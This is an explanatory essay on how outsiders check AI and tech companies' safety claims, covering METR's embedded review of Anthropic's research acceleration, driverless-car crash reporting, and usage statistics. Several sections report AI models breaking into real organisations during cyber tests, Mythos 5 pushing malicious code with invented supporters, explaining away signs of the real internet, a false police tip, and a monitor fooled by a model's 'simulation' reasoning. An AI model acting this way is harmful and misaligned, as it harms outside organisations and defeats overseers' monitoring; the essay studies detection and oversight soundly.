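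The main measurement comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in the two periods:

speed-up = rise per year since October 2025 ÷ rise per year before

METR's central estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With a speed-up of 1.9, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would rise by 19.

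The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for every decision about how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more heavily to benchmarks. The evidence that progress has become faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that its pace has doubled.

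METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this estimate was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. He also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A model that improves quickly at those tasks may improve more slowly at research that nobody knows how to grade.

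In his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

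### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Working inside the company also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

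The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is only 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording left out the uncertainty in a way that made the situation look less worrying. An outsider can find this kind of bias only by reading both versions.

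Anthropic's statement and METR's later estimate measure slightly different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) shows that the company was comparing the speed of its research with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, whatever the cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace by about 0.7, to 1.7 times the earlier rate. So METR's result of "about twice as fast" does not by itself contradict the company's "not yet". The problem was the wording of Anthropic's statement, given what the company had written in private.

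The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for how much AI may accelerate progress before the company must treat the risk more seriously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

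### Access, payment and redaction

Anthropic announced its new approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October, when the METR team was already at work. The company said it would give the team "employee-like access". It says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic says they should also be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

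EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received equipment and desks from Anthropic. Under the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a piece of information belongs in one of those categories.

METR's terms have changed a good deal within a year:

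| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Risk report, confidential supplement, written answers | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

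In November METR learned far more than before but could pass on a smaller share of it. Redactions alone are a poor measure of how open the reviews were, because a reviewer who has seen little confidential material has little to redact.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out what METR was allowed to disclose. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. The project began two months before that announcement, so it may have run on older terms.

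Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real safety argument, because if fast progress is part of the danger, a detailed account of what makes Anthropic fast could make the danger worse. But the same information is worth a lot of money to competitors, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep it secret anyway. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

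The redactions also hide the support for some conclusions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they cannot see it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to the company's competitors.

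Payment is less of a problem for METR than it was for the factory auditors in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of leading AI developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. Financially, METR could manage without a company's goodwill. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

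METR can do this work only if a company gives it access. METR was unusually frank about this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have left the pilot before approving the release of its confidential information, and METR would not have told the public. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

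METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the study's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But if the weak claims it leaves out are mostly unflattering, the published report will favour the companies.

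Letting companies withdraw silently could have caused a larger distortion. If they withdrew whenever the findings looked bad, the public would see reports only on companies with good results, even if every report was accurate. All four stayed to the end of this pilot, so the problem did not arise, but readers of a future study would need to know which companies had joined at the start.

### Can an evaluator that depends on access be independent?

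Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also considers the two organisations too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks that by this standard METR might have to withdraw altogether.

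This is a worry about cultural capture, in which an evaluator comes to see things the way the company does because the two share friends, offices and assumptions. It can happen without bribes or threats, and a conflict-of-interest policy about money will not prevent it. It is also hard to detect from outside, because a captured evaluator and a fair one may both praise a company that deserves it.

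METR's record is some evidence against the stronger versions of this charge. METR said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted its survey, that its evidence on misalignment was far from adequate, and that its public wording on acceleration was less informative than it should have been. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please the company would probably not have published all of that. But the record can't show what METR chose not to publish, and the admission in its spring report makes it reasonable to ask. The record also can't rule out that METR and Anthropic share an outlook, for example about which dangers deserve attention.

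The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR has said in the past that it never meant to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight. Anthropic seems to recognise part of the problem, since it aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

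The case for embedding evaluators anyway is that they can find things outsiders cannot. The data on unreleased models, the private wording about a factor of two and the unanswered survey question all came from confidential access, though METR did not need to be embedded at Anthropic to learn about the survey. Embedded evaluators can also ask follow-up questions and choose what to examine, instead of judging only what the company writes down. Preparing for a review can be useful too, as Anthropic found incidents while assembling material for METR. A government inspector with a legal right of entry could more easily insist on answers, but would need the same expertise.

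Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is premature to talk of verifying AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good results on the existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Without an agreed limit to measure against, two competent evaluators could reach different ratings from the same evidence.

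Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would then not have to trust METR's judgement on difficult scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that it was not lying. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices, and scientists with less to gain from fast progress could join the debate. Published evidence would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies. Cotra acknowledges that trade secrets will require some redactions.

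Six weeks later her employer, METR, published its assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative. By her standard, readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Outsiders can still use the public figures to argue about the speed-up of 1.9, and some of the caveats above come from people who did so.

Access and transparency also do not guarantee that evaluations are comparable. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said at a conference in October that evaluators need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. If METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and another group studied a competitor differently, a "low" for both would not mean they were equally safe.

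### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An accurate evaluation does little good if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations of leading AI models. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published policies.

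The researchers judged 179 of these findings to be significant risks by preset criteria. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and binding action followed in only one case.

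Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent, so the true share of findings that led to a change is probably higher than 14 percent, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A developer may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the fault. Lawyers and security staff sometimes have good reasons for that silence. Some findings also appeared shortly before the study ended, so the companies had little time to respond.

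Anthropic's announcement about its acceleration threshold shows how difficult it is to attribute a company's decision to an outside evaluation. The announcement came five days after METR called it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold, and METR's work may well have hastened it. But Anthropic gave its expectations of future models as the reason for the decision. The Belfer Center study's definition would not count such an announcement as a response to an outside evaluation, and a reader cannot tell whether it was one.

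Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures, modelled on those industries, for giving evaluators access, requiring companies to respond to findings, and checking that companies have fixed the problems. A company could still dispute a finding, but it would have to give its reasons publicly. At present, METR can recommend that Anthropic offer more precise answer choices in its next staff survey, but Anthropic does not have to do so.

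## Incident counts: driverless-car crashes and AI break-ins during tests

A count of incidents seems firmer than a risk rating, because a car either hit someone or it didn't. But a published count is the product of three numbers, and the company usually publishes only the result:

reported count = real events × detection rate × share reported

The share reported is the part of the detected events that the company publishes, which depends on its reporting boundary and its candour. Suppose a company had 200 incidents last year, found a quarter of them and published 40 percent of what it found. It reported 20. This year it reports 40, and any of these changes could be the reason:

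| | Real events | Detection rate | Share reported | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 25% | 40% | 20 |
| More harm | 400 | 25% | 40% | 40 |
| Better detection | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
| More candour | 200 | 25% | 80% | 40 |

The reported count can rise while the harm falls. If the company halves its incidents to 100 but finds 75 percent of them, it reports 30, which is 50 percent more than last year. Critics who treat every increase as bad news therefore give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

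### Crash reports that the law requires

Driverless cars have one of the better systems for counting incidents. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. The order also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

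In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes of driverless cars. Such a change could reduce the number of reports even if the cars drove exactly as before.

The order mainly increases the share of known crashes that companies report. It does much less to help detect crashes, because the deadline starts only when the company learns of one. NHTSA's first figures on driver assistance, published in 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them and Honda for 90. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these numbers. Tesla had a great many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other makers hear of a crash only if a customer complains.

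Even Tesla's crash detection was incomplete. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in about 18 percent of the crashes that police record. A maker that relied on airbag deployment alone would miss roughly four out of five of those crashes, even if it reported every crash it detected.

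Comparing a driverless fleet's crash reports with police records of human drivers' crashes will make the fleet look worse than it is, unless analysts first adjust the human figures upwards. A driverless car's sensors record scrapes that a human driver might never mention. NHTSA estimates that about 60 percent of crashes that damage only property, and about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police.

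Insurance claims avoid part of this difficulty because the people harmed file them. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Property damage claims were 88 percent lower for the driverless cars, and injury claims were 92 percent lower. The study was not independent, since Waymo took part in it, but Waymo could not have kept injured strangers from filing claims.

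### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order required, but left out the dragging. Its employees also met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. The DMV later said the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped. It learned from another government agency that there was more, asked Cruise for the full recording and received it about ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless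 permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman. They intended the video to show this, although more than 100 employees already knew that the car had moved after the impact or had dragged her. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the company had intended to deceive them at the meetings.

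Cruise had hired the firm, so readers had reason to be careful with that last finding. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is very little compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permit cost Cruise much more. A regulator that can stop a company from operating has a far stronger deterrent than its fines alone, though Cruise evidently did not expect to lose its permit over this.

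Cruise reported the crash on time, and its count of one was correct throughout. It would have passed a check that only compared the number of crashes with police records. Officials found the omission because they could obtain the raw recording and two agencies could compare what each had seen.

Hiding the crash altogether would have been much harder. The woman in hospital, the firefighters who had freed her from under the car, and the police looking for the driver who had hit her first all had information that Cruise did not control. Cruise had the video, but regulators had the authority to demand it.

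### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports. Tesla had to report crashes within one or five days of learning about them, but NHTSA had received many reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Tesla said a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA said it would look into the cause and extent of the delays and check whether any reports were still missing.

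Late reports distort a count even if every one arrives in the end. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes each month, and its maker reports half within the month and the rest six months later. The latest six months will each show 50 crashes and every older month 100, so the fleet will always seem to have become safer about half a year ago. Waiting until a month's count stops changing avoids this error, but does little to help a regulator who has to decide now whether to stop a fleet.

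Tesla's explanation may well be right, but only its internal records can show whether a software fault delayed the reports or the company chose to hold them back. Outsiders can see the delay because each report filed under the order gives both the month of the crash and the filing date. In 2025 Tesla also had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions of its crashes from the public data as confidential business information, so outsiders could count the crashes but not read how they happened.

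### Three break-ins, then four

AI companies use exercises on simulated networks to test whether their models can break into computer systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations during tests. The company identified them within a day by searching 141,006 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, from runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside partner called Irregular, was connected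 to the internet by mistake. Anthropic published the three cases on 30 July.

None of the three organisations had raised an alarm. Anthropic reached two of them before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Unlike in the Cruise crash, the people best placed to contradict Anthropic's count did not know anything had happened to them, so the count depended almost entirely on Anthropic's own search.

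To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for that search of its records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, which had been in talks about an independent review. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, before the other three, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

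Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to security, and the logs of AI agents working for other agents. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

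The count rose from three to four because detection improved, not because Claude had become more dangerous, since the added case was the oldest of the four. The disclosure is also evidence of Anthropic's candour, though METR was about to get access to the transcripts, and it would have been more embarrassing for Anthropic if METR had found the case first.

Detection had been weak because Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The first three incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of those six runs, and a sample of 10 percent would have had about a 47 percent chance.

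Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four, but its explanation of them also changed, which matters more for judging the risk and would be missed by someone who followed only the count. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mainly at fault. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied on what Claude wrote to make overly strong claims about what Claude believed.

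### What the count of four leaves out

The count of four covers incidents of a certain severity in records Anthropic holds. It leaves out two other cases from the same month.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own computers. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of these computers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July while trying to solve a security exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The model invented people to argue for the code, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI had no evidence that the agents had caused harm outside the test.

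Unlike Irregular, AISI gave the models internet access on purpose. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond what the testers had allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 involved the company's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic said that its September assessment did not cover AISI's case.

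The size of an incident count depends on the unit counted. AISI declared one security incident, which involved 10 runs and 19 separate actions. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because four runs that attacked the same organisation counted as one incident. AISI therefore had fewer incidents than Anthropic, but its one incident involved more runs than Anthropic's four combined.

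Rates are also hard to compare. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 percent of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first three incidents came from about one run in 23,500. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI counted only runs with open access and a very hard task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Claude would misbehave for an ordinary customer.

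The second case was much less serious. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, says the company did not find out for more than two months.

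Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on unintended actions of this kind, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. The report sorts the actions into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on data. It describes them as having minimal effects and being much less severe than the break-ins, which seems fair. September's statement about "similar or worse severity" therefore did not rule out less severe cases, and readers would have been mistaken to conclude from it that nothing else had gone wrong.

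The delays show how much depended on who was looking:

| Event | When it happened | Who discovered the AI's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About 7 months |
| Other three break-ins | From April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to nearly 4 months |
| AISI's incident | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
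| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | More than 2 months |

AISI found its case fastest, though with monitoring designed to protect its network in general. It says live monitoring of the test itself could have caught the behaviour sooner. AISI is also reporting on itself, since its own choices made the incident possible. Like Anthropic, it has gone back over old records, searching about 40,000 past transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

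Almost nothing that exposed Cruise was present in the AI break-ins. Nobody was injured, the police did not investigate, and the closest thing to a video was a transcript on the tester's own servers. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code noticed something wrong but had no obvious way of knowing that a government test was behind it. Legal duties to report AI incidents are also newer than those for crashes, and they don't help when nobody has found the incident.

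### Estimating what two searches missed

Two imperfect searches can sometimes reveal how much both of them missed. Biologists use this idea to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably took about a quarter of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman works better for small numbers:

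N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ is the number the first search found, n₂ the number the second found, m the number both found, and N the estimated total.

Suppose two teams search the same records separately for harmful conversations. One finds 30, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 31 × 25 / 13 − 1, or about 59. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different conversations, so they probably missed about 17. If 22 had been on both lists, the estimate would have been about 33, one more than the 32 they would have found.

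In the 1990s Junaid Razzak and Stephen Luby used the method on road accidents in Karachi. They compared police and ambulance records, and estimated that the official figures included 56 percent of road deaths and only 4 percent of serious injuries. Different organisations had collected the two sets of records for different reasons.

The formula also applies to Anthropic's searches. The first found three incidents, and the broad scan found those three and one more. The estimated total is 4 × 5 / 4 − 1 = 4, which suggests that the searches missed none.

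This is much less reassuring than it looks, because the formula returns n₂ whenever the second search finds everything the first one did (m = n₁). It would have given four whether the scan had missed no cases or a hundred. The estimate adds information only if each search had a fair chance of missing what the other found.

Anthropic's searches were not independent in that sense. When the company ran the broad scan, it already knew about all four incidents and what they looked like. If the scan had missed them, the company would have known the scan was faulty and presumably adjusted it. Both searches also used AI to read the company's own transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, so both would probably have missed any break-ins that left no clear sign in the text.

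Suppose 14 incidents happened. Four are obvious to anyone who opens the right files, and neither search can detect the other ten. The first search finds three of the obvious ones, because it never opens the file containing the fourth. The second finds all four. The formula again gives an estimate of four incidents in total, and the estimate would be the same if there were 50 undetectable incidents instead of ten.

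Even if the searches were independent, four cases would be too few to establish what share of incidents the scan catches. A scan that catches only 70 percent of incidents has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of finding all four known ones, and a scan that catches half has a 1 in 16 chance.

A second list from another source would be more informative. Irregular's network logs are an obvious candidate because they record connections regardless of what the model wrote about them. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and its partner could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and said in July that Irregular was also investigating. Irregular has found at least one similar case elsewhere. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, broke into a real website with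 the same name as a fictional company in the test. Code-sharing sites and affected organisations may have records that could provide further lists. If these sources turned up only the four known incidents, that would be much better evidence that there were no others than a third search of the same transcripts.

### Planting known cases

A more direct way to measure the detection rate is to plant some cases in the records and count how many the scan finds. Suppose a tester plants 50 realistic break-ins among millions of ordinary transcripts and the scan finds 40. Its detection rate is about 80 percent, with a range of 66 to 90 percent allowing for chance. If the same scan finds four real break-ins, the best estimate of the true number is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. If it had found only 15 of the planted cases, the estimate would be 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13.

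The method also helps interpret a scan that finds no incidents. If a scan misses each incident independently, one with a detection rate of 80 percent has less than a 1 percent chance of missing all three of three real incidents. With a detection rate of 30 percent, the chance is 34 percent, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there were none.

Anthropic did something close to this when it ran its monitoring systems on the incidents it already knew about. One system reviews transcripts after the fact, including the model's written reasoning and its actions. It would have caught two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When the researchers gave the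 monitor the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

A detection rate of two in three would therefore be misleading as well as imprecise. The identity treats the rate as a single number, but a system may easily find careless, minor cases and miss serious ones that come with a plausible excuse. In another of the three incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not noticed it and written about it. The broad scan found the Mythos 5 incident despite its plausible excuse, but nobody has published how the scan would do with a different one.

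Planted cases have to be varied, and some should include reasoning that explains away the harm. They measure only how well a search finds the kinds of incident the tester thought of. A method that catches 95 percent of planted break-ins might miss every false tip to police, and the test wouldn't reveal this if the tester planted no false tips.

Where the tester plants fake cases also matters. The July search failed because a whole set of transcripts was missing from those being searched. Adding fake cases to the searched transcripts would have shown how well the AI agent recognised a break-in, and the result could have been excellent even with that set missing. To expose the gap, a tester would have had to plant a case at the start of the process, in the systems where the tests store their records.

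The team that runs the search should not choose or know the planted cases, for the same reason that auditors in Gujarat did not know which of their readings the engineering colleges would check. METR, an outside group, has started related work. Its publication list includes two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. Both exposed new weaknesses. Such attacks show that a monitor can fail, but measuring how often it fails would take a large set of planted cases.

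METR has also agreed to investigate the four break-ins. Anthropic granted it access, for an initial eight weeks, to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. METR could plant cases of its own or compare the transcripts with Irregular's logs, and either would test the count of four better than another scan by Anthropic. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list showed no report on the break-ins.

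## Usage figures: users, conversations at risk and energy per prompt

Usage figures come from company logs, as Anthropic's count of break-ins did. Outsiders have a few more ways to check usage figures than they had for that count, because users can answer surveys, customers pay bills and power companies read meters. These checks work fairly well for the number of users, less well for the electricity used per prompt, and worst for the share of users in distress.

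### Users, accounts and people

A weekly user is supposed to be a person who used the product at least once in a seven-day period. But companies count accounts, or browsers when visitors don't log in. Someone who uses a work account, a private account and the logged-out version can count as three users, while a family sharing one account counts as one. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, acknowledges that such counts probably exceed the number of people.

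OpenAI has not said how much duplicate accounts inflate its count of weekly ChatGPT users. Facebook estimated that duplicates made up about 11 percent of its monthly accounts in late 2020. If the same share applied to ChatGPT, its 1.2 billion weekly users would be about 1.07 billion people.

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Growth between those dates was uneven. In late July, internal company data showed just under a billion weekly users, according to Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026). OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025. A day later, the company announced that it had passed a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). On 2 November its head of consumer products,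 Adam Fry, said it had 1.2 billion. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) puts the gain at 200 million in two months.

The count rose by roughly 100 million in the five months to July, hardly at all in August, and then by roughly 200 million in the next two months. The last jump may well be real, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, as many schools were going back. But a change in how the company counts visitors who don't log in could also have caused it, and the totals alone aren't enough to rule that out.

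Surveys count people instead of accounts. In mid-2025 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed six mostly wealthy countries and found that 22 percent of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. At the time, OpenAI claimed about 700 million weekly users, roughly one adult in eight worldwide. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since people in richer countries are more likely to be online. But a survey of six countries could not detect a worldwide overcount of 10 or 20 percent, and people misremember how often they use an app.

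Research firms also estimate use from panels of volunteers whose phones or browsers they track. App panels and web panels each miss people who use only the other version, and adding their estimates counts anyone who uses both twice. Panels are better for checking trends than for estimating totals. If a company's user count jumped by 20 percent while the panels stayed flat, a change in how the company defines a user would be a more likely explanation than new users.

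The number of paying users is easier to confirm because it can be checked against revenue. DoNews reports more than 100 million paying users for December, compared with over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users in February. If subscribers paid a hypothetical average of $15 a month, 100 million would bring in $18 billion a year, and audited subscription revenue far below that would contradict the claim. The number of free users can't be checked this way, and on these figures they make up more than nine tenths of the total.

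### How companies sort conversations

Companies use AI models to sort conversations because staff could not read those of a billion people, and users would object to them trying. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's models labelled a sample of messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers saw the labels but not the messages. They found that about 73 percent of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. To test the labels, they had people classify a set of public conversations and compared their labels with the models'.

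Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude then names the groups. To protect privacy, analysts see only groups that contain enough different users. In a test on about 19,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. That is accurate enough to show that many people use Claude for programming, but Clio is of little help with rare harms because the privacy rule removes the smallest groups.

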